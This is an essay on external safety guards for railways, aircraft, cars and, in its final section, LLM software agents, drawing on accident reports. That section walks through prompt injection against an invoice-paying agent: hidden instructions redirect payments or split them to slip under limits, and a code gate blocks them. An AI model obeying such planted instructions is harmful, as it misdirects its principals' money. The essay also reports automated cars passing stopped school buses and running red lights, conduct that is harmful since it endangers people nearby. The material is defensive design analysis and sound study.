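The Metro had received warnings. The control centre's software raised an alarm whenever a section's readings made no sense, which happened about 8,000 times a week across the network. The Metro classed these alarms as minor, and the software deleted any that nobody acknowledged within a minute. The installation crew had reported the circuit flickering between clear and occupied. Another crew saw the same thing the next day but did not report it, because the flickering stopped while they were looking for the cause.

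The Metro had also had this failure before. In 2005, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stationary trains in succession. Both times, the operator of the following train saw the train ahead and braked. The operators estimated that they stopped about 50 feet short in one case and 20 feet in the other. Engineers found that such a circuit could detect a train at either end of its section but miss one in the middle, so they added a test in the middle. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after Fort Totten knew about the new procedure.

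The operator at Fort Totten also applied the emergency brake, but too late. The NTSB calculated that the whole rear of the stationary train came into view at 470 feet. Braking then would still have led to a collision at about 24 mph, and braking three seconds later to one at 44 mph. But part of the train was visible from about 1,180 feet. Slowing from 55 mph to 24 removes about 81 per cent of a train's kinetic energy, so if that takes 470 feet, a complete stop takes roughly 580. A detector that recognised the train from the partial view would have had about seven seconds to order braking in time to stop.

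Learned perception might therefore have prevented this collision, if it had been set to brake hard for a partly hidden train on a curve with freight tracks on both sides. The operator had less reason to suspect a problem, because the automatic system had stopped the train for traffic and then released it, as it did on many journeys. The NTSB cites research showing that people tend to miss failures in automation that has been reliable.

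A conventional program could have caught the fault days earlier. The Metro calculated speeds from current readings alone, ignoring where trains had just been. But a train that has entered a section and has not reached the next one must still be there. After Rosslyn, engineers wrote a program that searched past records for trains that disappeared from the readings too soon, and recommended running it every month. The Metro could find no record that anyone had done so. The NTSB urged it to run such a check in real time.

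### Speed limits lost in a restart

On Britain's Cambrian lines, ETCS sends movement authorities and speed limits to trains by radio, and there are no trackside signs for temporary limits. In October 2017, seven temporary limits were in force on the coastal section, all at level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how all seven disappeared overnight.

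Late on 19 October, the radio block centre, the computer that issues movement authorities, received a conflicting request from a train and restarted itself. Its designers had chosen a restart as the safe response to such conflicts, and these restarts happened ten to twelve times a year. The restart erased the temporary speed limits but not the permanent ones, which were stored in memory that survives a restart. A separate server was supposed to send the temporary limits again, but one of its software processes had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, and the server sent nothing.

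Before letting trains run again, signallers had to check the limits by comparing a screen with a printed list. The process that had failed also updated the screen, so the screen still showed the data from before the restart, with a green flag for every limit. The screen matched the list, so the signallers resumed the service.

This check was part of the safety case. The supplier had developed the server to SIL 2, but the system as a whole needed SIL 4, and the supplier relied on the signallers to close the gap. That could work only if the screen got its information by a different path from the one that loaded the limits. Nobody had written this requirement down, and RAIB thinks the programmers probably did not know of it. The only other signs of the fault were a brief error message in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and the flags all reappearing at once that night, when they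 usually came back one at a time.

The next morning, three trains ran over the line and their drivers reported no problems. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported that the cab display was wrong. Nobody was hurt, but someone on a crossing who sees a train 100 metres away has 12 seconds to get clear if it is travelling at 30 km/h and 4.5 seconds if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

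Drivers are supposed to read a weekly notice of temporary limits and report any that are missing from the display, so an attentive driver could catch this fault, and one did. RAIB observes that reliance on the display may override what drivers remember from the notice. A camera would not have helped, because there was no sign to read. A program on the train could have compared the day's limits with the previous day's and flagged the difference, without any learned software. Staff now check daily that trains are receiving the limits, and after a restart they verify the upload with a separate data logger.

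The fault was dangerous because a train that receives a movement authority without a temporary speed limit runs at the normal speed for the line, whereas a train that receives no authority stops. Designers could make missing limits stop trains too, by forbidding the radio block centre to issue any authority until it holds a complete, numbered list of temporary limits, even if the list is empty. Engineers on a French line with a similar system had moved the temporary limits to permanent memory for operational reasons, which removed the weakness without their knowing it was there. The supplier did not do the same on the Cambrian lines because it trusted the signallers' check. RAIB recommended a technical solution that would make that check unnecessary, and Stewart (2024), writing for the British rail regulator, records the recommendation as closed.

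### A backup computer with no record of a crossover

In Hong Kong, an attempt to avoid common-cause failure led to a collision. The railway operator MTR was testing new signalling on its Tsuen Wan line at night, with no passengers aboard. *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by the city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), explains the design.

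One computer controlled the trains in each area, and a second stayed synchronised with it, ready to take over at once. A third was to take over if both failed. If all three had held identical data, one bad item could have disabled them all, so the designers chose six kinds of data that the third computer would not copy. One was the record of areas where trains' paths conflict, such as a crossover between two tracks. When the third computer took over, it was to rebuild this record by combining live reports from the trackside with its own stored data.

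Because of a programming error made in July 2017, the third computer never ran the routine that would have given it a record of the conflict area at Central station. On 18 March 2019, MTR used 34 trains to practise for a failure of the first two computers. When the third took over without that record, train protection allowed two trains onto the crossover together. One, moving at 19 km/h, struck the other, moving at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and were discharged the same day.

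The design documents listed some kinds of data that the third computer would not copy, but the list left out the conflict areas. Later checks did not reveal that the routine was failing, and the contractor had not fully simulated conflicting routes with the third computer in charge. An independent safety assessor had warned MTR in October 2018 that defects in the assurance process might lead to an unsafe incident. The assessor raised further concerns twice in early 2019, the second time thirteen days before the collision, but MTR had not asked it to judge whether the system was ready for trial running.

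There was a sound reason to keep the data separate, but doing so meant adding code that mattered only after two other computers had failed, and which was therefore easy to leave untested. Felix Schmid, a signalling specialist who advised EMSD, reported that MTR had asked for the third computer to meet a strict availability target. Its purpose, then, was to keep trains running when a two-computer system would normally have stopped them. In its summary of the findings, EMSD (2019) adds that MTR should have avoided relying too heavily on its contractor.

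One driver pressed the emergency stop button, but too late, and EMSD's consultants concluded that staff could not reasonably have done more. Learned perception might have had a fair chance of stopping the train in time, because a train moving at 19 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs only about 14 metres to stop, plus five metres for each second of delay. It would have had to recognise quickly that the other train was crossing its path rather than passing on the next track.

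### Keeping messages intact and up to date

Correct data can still be lost, delayed or altered on the way to the train. The European standard for safety messages, now in a new edition as CENELEC's *EN 50159:2026* (2026), lets engineers send them over ordinary networks if the equipment at each end checks them. Schlehuber, Heinrich and colleagues, in *Challenges and Approaches in Securing Safety-Relevant Railway Signalling*, explain that the checks depend on who can reach the network. In a closed network, which excludes unauthorised access, the equipment must deal with bit errors, delays and lost connections. In an open network, it must also check that each message is genuine, unaltered, recent and in the right order.

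The IEC's international version of the standard lists seven threats. The table gives an example of each and the usual defence, and draws on a similar scheme for industrial networks in the OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*.

| Threat | Example on a railway | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | An old movement authority arrives a second time | Sequence number |
| Deletion | A message shortening an authority never arrives | Sequence number and time limit |
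| Insertion | An extra message appears in the exchange | Sequence number and sender's identity |
| Re-sequencing | "Stop", sent last, arrives before an earlier "proceed" | Sequence number |
| Corruption | A distance of 500 metres becomes 5,000 | Check code |
| Delay | A message arrives after the situation has changed | Time stamp or time limit |
| Masquerade | A stranger's message appears to come from the control centre | Cryptographic authentication |

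A check code is a number that the sender calculates from a message's content and sends with it. The receiver repeats the calculation to detect changes. A 32-bit code misses about one random corruption in four billion. It offers little protection against a deliberate change, because whoever alters the message can also attach a new code. Cryptographic authentication prevents this by making the calculation depend on a secret key.

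The harm a delay does depends on the message. A train simply waits if an extension of its authority arrives late, but if an order to stop short is late, the train continues on a permission that no longer holds. Railways can therefore set a time limit after which a train that has received no valid message must brake. At 160 km/h, each additional second in that limit lets the train travel another 44 metres, but a very short limit would stop trains whenever the radio signal faded for a moment.

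None of these defences tests whether a message is true. The Cambrian trains received genuine, recent and uncorrupted messages, which would have passed every check in the table.

### Attacks that stop trains and attacks that let them move

*Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that railway safety engineering assumes failures happen at random and independently, but an attacker can cause several at once and make false data look plausible. The effect on safety depends largely on whether the attacker can only withdraw a train's permission to move or can also grant it.

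In August 2023, unauthorised radio signals stopped about twenty trains in north-western Poland. The signals imitated the "radio-stop", an emergency call that makes every train in range brake, and the radio system did not authenticate the sender. Because the call could only stop trains, the signals caused delays, not a collision. There is a case for leaving such a call unauthenticated, because authentication might block a genuine warning from a driver who has just seen an obstruction on the line.

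Railways cannot fully prevent this kind of disruption. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026) rates radio jamming as a very high risk even with every security control it considers in place, and encryption does not help a blocked message get through. Stopping is usually safe, but a train may stop in a tunnel, and a long stoppage forces staff back to manual methods. On the Cambrian lines, signallers and drivers relied on spoken and written instructions for hours while technicians tried to restore the speed limits.

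Many freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that reports the brake pressure there and can apply the brakes when the driver sends a radio command. In July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that the radio link had weak authentication, so an outsider might be able to send brake commands that stopped the train suddenly or caused its brakes to fail. The agency knew of no such attack. Brake failure would be more serious than a sudden stop, because train protection relies on the brakes as its fallback.

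Authentication makes it much harder for an outsider to forge a permission, but it does not help if the attacker controls the equipment that issues permissions. *Rule-based Anomaly Detection for Railway Signalling Networks* (2020) considers an attacker who has compromised the signal box. The signal box's commands would still pass authentication, and the equipment at the points and signals would carry them out because it has no information about the layout or other trains. To catch a harmful command, something outside the signal box has to check it against the rules for safe operation.

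Safety approval can also delay urgent security fixes. Engineers normally repair a security weakness as soon as they learn of it, but Schlehuber and colleagues write that approving a change to safety-related signalling typically takes several months. They propose surrounding the safety equipment with a separate security layer that engineers can update without changing the approved software inside.

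A camera on the train could reveal that a permission to proceed was false if another train or an obstacle was in view, but it could not show that an order to stop was false, because the reason for a genuine order may be several kilometres ahead. Learned software that could cancel stop orders would also give attackers another way to make a train move.

### Guards that people switched off

The train that derailed near Santiago de Compostela in 2013 entered an 80 km/h curve at 179 km/h. The sideways force on a train in a curve grows with the square of its speed, so the force was about five times what it would have been at the limit. The driver had been on the phone to the conductor and had lost track of the train's position.

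The train carried ETCS equipment, but the operator, Renfe, had switched it off on trains of this type the year before because it was unreliable. They ran under an older system that enforced signals but not the speed limit at this curve. How much difference ETCS would have made is disputed. The trackside equipment ended a few kilometres before the curve, so ETCS would not have supervised the curve. But the driver would have had to acknowledge the change on leaving the equipped section, and that might have been enough of a reminder.

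The railway relied on the driver to slow down, as any attentive driver would have. A camera would have been a poor substitute, because braking from 200 km/h to 80 km/h at 0.7 m/s² takes about 1,850 metres and the curve becomes visible only when the train is much closer. The train needed its position and a stored speed limit. After the accident, the infrastructure manager, Adif, added beacons that made the older system enforce the lower speed.

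In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, the kind of narrow guard that Bloomfield and Rushby consider assurable. Uber disabled this system whenever its own computer was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

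The NTSB's report on that crash shows that the learned perception system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. The software then delayed its response for one second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent needless braking. The human operator, who was supposed to be the safeguard, had been looking at a phone. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

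In both cases, people disabled a guard because it was causing trouble and left a person to do its job. This broke the no-bypass condition, under which the controller may act only through the guard, so any safety claim that relied on the guard no longer held. Developers can make this harder by letting the learned policy drive only while the guard reports that it is working, much as European rules allow automatic train operation only under ETCS. They also have to deal with the problem that led people to switch the guard off. Uber later changed its radar's frequency and kept Volvo's braking active while its own computer drove.

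### When learned perception can check the outside channel

Learned perception can help when the outside channel omits something that is visible from the train in time to stop. That was probably true at Fort Totten and possibly in Hong Kong. On the Cambrian lines and at Santiago, a speed limit was missing, and comparing stored data would have been more reliable than looking for the limit from the train.

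Even where the danger is visible, most disagreements will be the camera's mistakes, because wrong-side failures are rare. Suppose the track circuit misses a train in the section ahead on one approach in ten million. Suppose also that the camera software recognises 96 per cent of such trains and falsely reports a train on one approach in 10,000. In ten million approaches, the software would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch about one real failure. A railway might accept 1,000 needless emergency stops to prevent a collision like the one at Fort Totten, but its staff would be tempted to switch the detector off.

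To limit disruption, the train can slow down when the camera and the track circuit disagree at long range, wait for a better view, and use the emergency brake only for an obstacle that is clearly there. The railway can also record where disagreements happen. If false alarms were independent, two consecutive trains would both raise one at the same section about once in 100 million times, so a repeated disagreement would be good reason to send a technician. But it would not be proof, because a signal post that looks like a train in evening light may mislead every passing camera.

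The check is also less useful if the learned software has been trained to agree with the channel it is checking. Developers who need millions of images of clear track may be tempted to use the signalling to label them. Any picture taken while a track circuit was failing to detect a train would then be labelled "clear", and a network trained on enough of these could learn to ignore trains. Feeding the signalling's current report into the network carries a similar risk, because that report would almost always be right during training. The software might then give too little weight to the camera images, much as the operator at Fort Totten had little reason to doubt a command to proceed.

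## Maps, geofences and road data as limits on aircraft and cars

ETCS can limit whoever drives a train because it has its own data, controls the brake and can leave the train standing safely. Few systems on aircraft and cars have all three. The table compares five aircraft and car systems.

| System | What it senses | Who controls the actuator | Safe action | Main dangers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
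| Ground-collision system on a fighter | Position and stored terrain | The guard, unless the pilot overrides it | Roll upright and pull up | Other aircraft, engine failure |
| Drone geofence | Position and a stored boundary | The guard or the pilot, depending on the design | Turn back, hover or land | Everything inside the fence |
| Speed assistance in a car | Road signs, stored limits or both | The driver | Slow to the limit | Everything except speeding |
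| Traffic-signal data | The signal's state, by radio | The driver or the car's driving software | Stop at the line | People and vehicles in the junction |
| Automatic emergency braking | Objects ahead, often by radar | The guard | Brake hard | Collisions from the side or behind |

### A fighter that pulls itself up

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when a crash is imminent. It works in five steps.

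1. The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights.
2. Satellite navigation and motion sensors supply its position, speed and attitude, which is the way it is tilted. The system uses the position to look up the ground ahead.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre now. The FAA VAIL project, which documents this kind of software, distinguishes this path from a simple extension of the present course. Developers model it on real or simulated flights in which the autopilot performs the manoeuvre.
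4. As long as the escape path clears the terrain by a set margin, the system does nothing.
5. When the margin is about to disappear, the flight computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

The calculation resembles an ETCS braking curve. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. After gravity, a 5g pull leaves about 4g, or 39 m/s², to bend the path upwards. The path is then an arc of radius

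R = v²/a = 250²/39 ≈ 1,600 metres

and the aircraft loses R(1 − cos 30°), or about 215 metres, before it levels out. It is also descending at 125 metres per second, so a two-second roll costs another 250 metres. The system has to act at least 465 metres above the ground, plus its margin.

The system should also act no earlier than necessary, because fighter pilots train close to the ground and can override it. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command lists a design rule that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions".

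### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from one of the developers, reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Air Force Magazine reports that in the first save, during a steep gun attack, the system recovered the aircraft a split second before it would have hit the ground. In another, a student pilot had fainted, and the system rolled the aircraft upright as the student regained consciousness.

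Counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened, and experts can disagree. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three occasions between 2016 and 2021 when the system took over an F-22, another fighter. Lockheed Martin's development division counted one as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. A list of saves also leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths from flying into terrain. If such deaths are 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths, about a quarter of the total would remain, from causes such as collisions between aircraft.

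The design has spread to the F-35, and Seapower reports that the US Marine Corps asked for a similar system for its older Hornets. Large aircraft need a different design because they climb less steeply. An F-16 has enough thrust to escape almost any terrain with one manoeuvre, but a transport aircraft that can climb at only 5 degrees needs almost seven kilometres to rise 600 metres, so it may have to turn away from a mountain instead. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, a US Air Force thesis, addressed this by continually calculating either three or five preplanned escape paths. The project tested both versions against mountainous terrain in a modified Learjet. Computing the optimal path would have been too slow in flight, so the thesis used it only to judge the preplanned ones.

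### When the guard loses its position

In May 2023 an F-16 crashed in South Korea although it carried Auto GCAS. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* traces the accident to a partial loss of electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, while the aircraft was in cloud. The power loss disabled the navigation unit. Auto GCAS reported a failure and stopped protecting the aircraft. The pilot's main attitude display kept moving but gave false readings without any warning. The pilot became disoriented, came out of the cloud too low to recover and ejected 710 feet above the ground, with minor injuries.

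This was a common-cause failure. The pilot and the guard depended on the same navigation unit, so the guard stopped working when the pilot lost the horizon. Nine days earlier, the aircraft had shown the same Auto GCAS fault, and technicians had replaced the navigation unit's batteries. The investigators found no evidence that this was relevant to the crash and could not establish why the power failed.

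ETCS can stop a train when it loses essential data. Auto GCAS has no equivalent response, because pulling up without knowing the aircraft's attitude could drive an upside-down aircraft into the ground. When it loses attitude data, it can only leave the pilot in control. A learned policy that replaced the pilot would therefore need a source of attitude and position that did not share Auto GCAS's power supply or navigation unit.

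### Fences for drones

A geofence guard needs even less information than Auto GCAS, because it only compares the drone's position with a stored boundary. A small drone flying at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. A one-second delay adds 20 metres and a position error adds another five, so the guard has to act 65 metres before the boundary. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the guard loses its reliable position, and the drone has to land or use another source of position data.

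Some geofences only advise the pilot. In January 2025 the drone manufacturer DJI replaced its block on flights into restricted zones in the United States with a warning that the pilot could dismiss. The drone still had the boundary and its own position, but its software no longer stopped it from crossing. A geofence of this kind would not limit a learned policy that could dismiss the warning.

Even an enforced geofence does not protect people, power lines or other aircraft inside it. A delivery company could therefore prove that its drone will stay within its permitted area and still have no evidence that the drone will avoid hitting people there.

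### A standard for bounding complex functions

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes a general form of this architecture for unmanned aircraft. ASTM, an American standards body, approved the current edition, F3269-21, in July 2021 and published it that November, four years after the first edition, and lists it as active.

A "complex function" in this standard is anything that has not been through accepted aviation design checks, such as a neural network, a part bought from the car industry or a person. In the standard's example of a ground-collision system, the complex function is the pilot, who is licensed but may occasionally be disoriented or unconscious. The standard uses a Simplex design, in which a safety monitor can switch control from the complex function to an assured fallback called the recovery function, and adds an input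 manager to check incoming data.

Designers set two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers the recovery function, and crossing the outer one means the arrangement has failed. The space between them has to allow for every delay, from reading the sensors to completing the recovery.

Designers also have to calculate where the protection works. Let D_M be all the operating conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF all those in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The protected region is their overlap:

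D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

Suppose a drone's monitor works wherever there is satellite reception, and its recovery function needs at least a fifth of the battery to fly the drone home. A drone with good reception and a nearly empty battery is outside the protected region, because its monitor could detect a problem that its recovery function could not solve. The standard forbids operation outside this region. Even inside it, a drone can face dangers that no monitor looks for, so designers need a separate list of hazards.

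Developers of learned software may be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The standard warns against using the guard as a substitute for good design. It also calls for an acceptable rate of false alarms and measures to stop the system switching rapidly back and forth.

The input manager may accept data from unassured sources if the data pass its checks. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements with known physical behaviour. Such a comparison might have exposed the false attitude display in South Korea, where the display showed the nose rising by 18 degrees in less than a second while the pilot was pushing it down. These comparisons are much less useful for camera perception, because when the software misses a pedestrian, its output looks like an ordinary empty road.

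### Speed limits from signs and maps

Cars already carry a simple outside limit. Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which determines the speed limit and prompts the driver to keep to it. The rules let manufacturers use cameras, digital maps or both, and the two sources fail in different ways:

| Situation | Camera | Map |
|---|---|---|
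| Temporary limit at roadworks | Can read the sign | Usually lacks it unless it receives live updates |
| Sign hidden by a lorry or snow | Misses it | Unaffected |
| Limit that applies without a sign, as in many towns | Has to infer it from the surroundings | Can store it |
| Slip road beside a motorway | May read the wrong road's sign | May place the car on the wrong road |
| Limit changed last week | Reads the new sign | Out of date until the next update |

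To gain approval, a system has to show the correct limit over at least 90 per cent of the distance in a road test. A car that only just met this standard and drove 15,000 kilometres a year on similar roads could show the wrong limit for 1,500 kilometres. Giving the system absolute control at that accuracy would be unwise, because a car on the motorway might brake sharply after reading a 30 km/h sign on a slip road. The rules therefore let the driver override the prompt or switch the system off for the journey, so the system is advisory and has far less authority than train protection.

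Developers of an automated car could make better use of the same data by applying the lower of the two limits. The car would speed only where both limits were too high. Suppose each is too high over 2 per cent of the distance. If their errors were unrelated, both would be too high over 0.04 per cent, or six kilometres in 15,000. But the errors may be related, because many mapmakers collect speed limits with cameras on survey vehicles, and a sign hidden behind a branch may be missing from both sources. The car would also drive more slowly than necessary wherever either limit was too low. Even a correct limit may be much too fast in fog or when children are beside the road.

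### What a traffic signal can report

Traffic signals can send their state to cars by radio. One message gives the colour for each movement through the junction and the time until it changes. Another describes the lanes so that the car can work out which colour applies to it. A car that matches the message to the wrong lane may obey the wrong light, just as a train that reads signals by camera may obey the wrong signal.

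The data come from the controller that operates the lamps, so low sun and fog do not affect them. American signal cabinets also contain a conflict monitor, which switches the lights to flashing if two conflicting movements have green at once. This resembles part of an interlocking, but an interlocking also checks that the line ahead is clear, and a traffic signal normally does not check that the junction is empty. A green light permits a car to enter only if the way is clear, so the car still has to look for a fallen cyclist or a lorry running a red light.

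Few junctions transmit these messages. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation published a plan to equip a quarter of the signalled junctions in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. A car cannot follow the railway's rule of stopping whenever it receives no permission, because it would stop at most junctions in the country.

A guard can still use the messages to withhold permission. If the message is red, the guard stops the car at the line, whatever the camera software detects. If it is green, the car goes only if its perception also finds the way clear. If there is no message, the car falls back on its cameras and the ordinary rules of priority. If the car also had a stored list of equipped junctions, a missing message at one of them would indicate a fault, and the car should approach slowly enough to stop.

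### Level crossings, school buses and dark signals

Three kinds of incident involving automated cars in the United States in 2025 illustrate how much such data could help.

In October the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software after reports that cars using it had run red lights. NHTSA also planned to examine how the software behaved at level crossings, where drivers had complained that it failed to stop for trains. The same month, NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi company Waymo after one of its cars drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty similar cases, some of which happened after Waymo had changed its software. Waymo issued a recall in December.

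On 20 December a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as an all-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays.

| Situation | Outside data that could limit the car | Safe action | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train approaching a level crossing | The crossing's location from a map, and its warning state by radio | Stop before the crossing | A car trapped on the tracks by a queue ahead; crossings without a transmitter |
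| School bus stopped for children | A radio message from the bus when its stop arm is out | Stop and wait | Children crossing when there is no bus; buses without a transmitter |
| Traffic signal without power | A map that records a signal there | Stop, then take turns with other traffic | Other drivers who do not stop; cars that wait too long |

The level crossing is the closest to a railway signal, because the railway already detects the train to switch on the warning lights. If the crossing also sent that warning as data, a conventional guard could stop the car even if the car's cameras missed the lights. The map alone would help less, but the guard could still use it to slow the car at every crossing and keep it off the tracks until there was room on the far side.

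A map cannot show where a school bus has stopped, so the bus would have to transmit its position and the state of its stop arm. The guard would then need only that data and the rule for that type of road. Such a signal would probably have prevented many of the violations, if Waymo's software could not ignore it.

More data would have helped least in San Francisco. The cars could already detect that the signals were dark, and a signal without power could not have sent a message unless its transmitter had a battery. The difficulty was deciding when to go. A train held at a red signal is usually safe, but a car that stops in a junction can block other traffic and emergency vehicles, and a guard that can only command a stop cannot prevent this. Bloomfield and Rushby cite San Francisco's reports of dozens of earlier incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews.

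### A guard that shares the car's perception

No outside channel reports the position of an ordinary pedestrian, so the guard has to rely on perception. Several proposed guards check the car's planned movements against safe distances or traffic law. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that they use the same local model as the driving software. If perception misses a pedestrian, that model shows an empty lane and the guard approves the plan to drive on, like the guard that shared a train's camera and let it pass a red signal. To see how much such a guard is worth, let q be the probability that perception misses a pedestrian in the car's path, r the probability that the policy acts dangerously when perception is right, and g the probability that the guard fails to catch such an action. The probability of a dangerous action is then

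q + (1 − q) × r × g

Suppose q is one in 10,000 and r is one in 1,000. Without a guard, g is 1 and the car acts dangerously in about 11 of every 10,000 encounters. A perfect guard reduces g to 0 and prevents ten of those 11. The remaining one comes from q, so verifying the guard more carefully cannot prevent it. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, q belongs in C, the term for anything that defeats both channels together.

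Developers can reduce it by giving the guard its own sensors, or at least its own perception software. The guard can also use a simpler local model. The driving software must distinguish a pedestrian from a bicycle to predict where each will go, while the guard could treat both as unidentified objects and keep a wide space around them. How much this helps depends on how often both systems miss the same pedestrian, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that the two systems fail independently. They mention a pedestrian whom another car threw under the wheels of a robotaxi in San Francisco, and doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

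Two separate local models will also disagree, often over something harmless. Merging them into one avoids the disagreement but can introduce new errors, as in the Uber crash, where the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a system that predicts what its sensors should detect next and investigates when the prediction fails. For instance, if a car ahead suddenly disappears from the model, the system would slow down in case an undetected white lorry is hiding it. This could recover an object that perception had found and then lost, but not a pedestrian it had never detected.

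Bloomfield and Rushby would still put a conventional emergency brake behind the learned systems for assurance, much as a nuclear plant has a control system, a second system that keeps it within limits, and a shutdown system as the last resort. The learned systems would make emergency braking rare, and the safety claim would rest on the brake. That claim would be narrow at present, because in American Automobile Association tests they report, current emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and did nothing to prevent side collisions at junctions.

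Sometimes operators can change the task so that the guard does not need to recognise pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a driverless shuttle bus that, like existing driverless metros, runs on an isolated track instead of sharing the road.

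## Permissions and records as limits on software agents

A software agent acts on text that strangers may have written. The agent consists of a language model and a conventional program around it. The program gives the model a task, such as paying this month's invoices, and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which specifies a tool and the details it needs, such as the supplier and amount for a payment. The program carries out the call, returns the result to the model and waits for the next call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that the program controls whether each call is executed, so engineers can place a guard there.

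The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or an invoice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. He doubts that better training will ever remove the problem and advises developers to constrain the system's actions with safeguards that contain no language model. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers have long used similar methods for bought-in software of uncertain origin.

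### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The payment tool accepts a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Before the payment goes out, a gate, which is a guard made of ordinary code, applies five limits:

1. The agent's access rights let it request payments but not edit the supplier register, the orders or the limits themselves.
2. The command has fixed fields. The supplier number must be in the register, and the amount must be a positive number. There is no field for a bank account, because the gate takes the account from the register.
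3. Without approval, the agent may spend at most £5,000 on one payment and £20,000 in a day.
4. The company's database must show an order that covers the amount, a delivery against that order and no earlier payment of the same invoice.
5. A larger payment needs the approval of somebody who did not place the order.

One invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the money to a new bank account. The model may follow it, but the payment command has no field for an account number, and the gate blocks any attempt to edit the register. If the instruction is instead to pay a registered supplier £30,000 in ten payments of £3,000, each is within the single-payment limit, but the seventh would exceed the £20,000 daily cap, so the gate blocks it. The cap limits losses but does not prevent them, and over 20 working days it would allow £400,000 in payments if the recorded orders and deliveries were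 large enough to cover them.

Google's payment protocol for shopping agents uses similar limits. According to *Agents of Commerce*, the user signs a mandate, a contract that can specify the item's attributes, a maximum price and the timing of the purchase. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, the protocol's own description, says that trust in a payment rests on this signed proof of what the user wanted, rather than on inferences from the agent's behaviour.

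The checks have to be exact. For example, a gate that accepts any web address ending in "company.com" also accepts "notcompany.com". *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four gates on 33 variants of its attacks. A gate that checked only which tool the agent was using would have let 27 through. A gate with simple checks on the details would have let 18 through, and one with stricter checks would have let six through. A gate that also tied each permission to the current task would have let only one through.

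### How the gate compares with an interlocking

| | Interlocking | Gate for a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Currents and contacts on the track | The command, and records that people or programs entered earlier |
| What decides | Fixed logic and a control table | Ordinary code and a written policy |
| What it refuses | A route with any condition unconfirmed | A command that no rule permits or that does not match the records |
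| What happens after a refusal | The train waits | The agent receives an error message and may try something else |

The biggest difference, in the first row, is that a wagon changes the current in a track circuit whether or not anybody reports it, while a delivery record exists only if somebody enters it. The gate therefore depends on honest and careful record-keeping, much as resetting an axle counter depends on what staff report. If the agent could update the supplier register from the emails it reads, one false email could change both the payment request and the record used to check it.

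Records can also change between the check and the payment. Suppose two agents find that the company has spent £17,000 today, and each then pays £3,000. Both payments pass the check, but the total is £23,000. To prevent this, the database has to lock the total until the first payment is complete, as an interlocking locks the points before it clears a signal.

Missing information is dangerous when a rule allows an action by default. "Pay only if a delivery is on record" blocks the payment when the record is missing, whereas "do not pay if a dispute is on record" allows it. The second rule has the same weakness as Robinson's first track signal, which showed a clear line when no current reached it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) therefore prefer the first form for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

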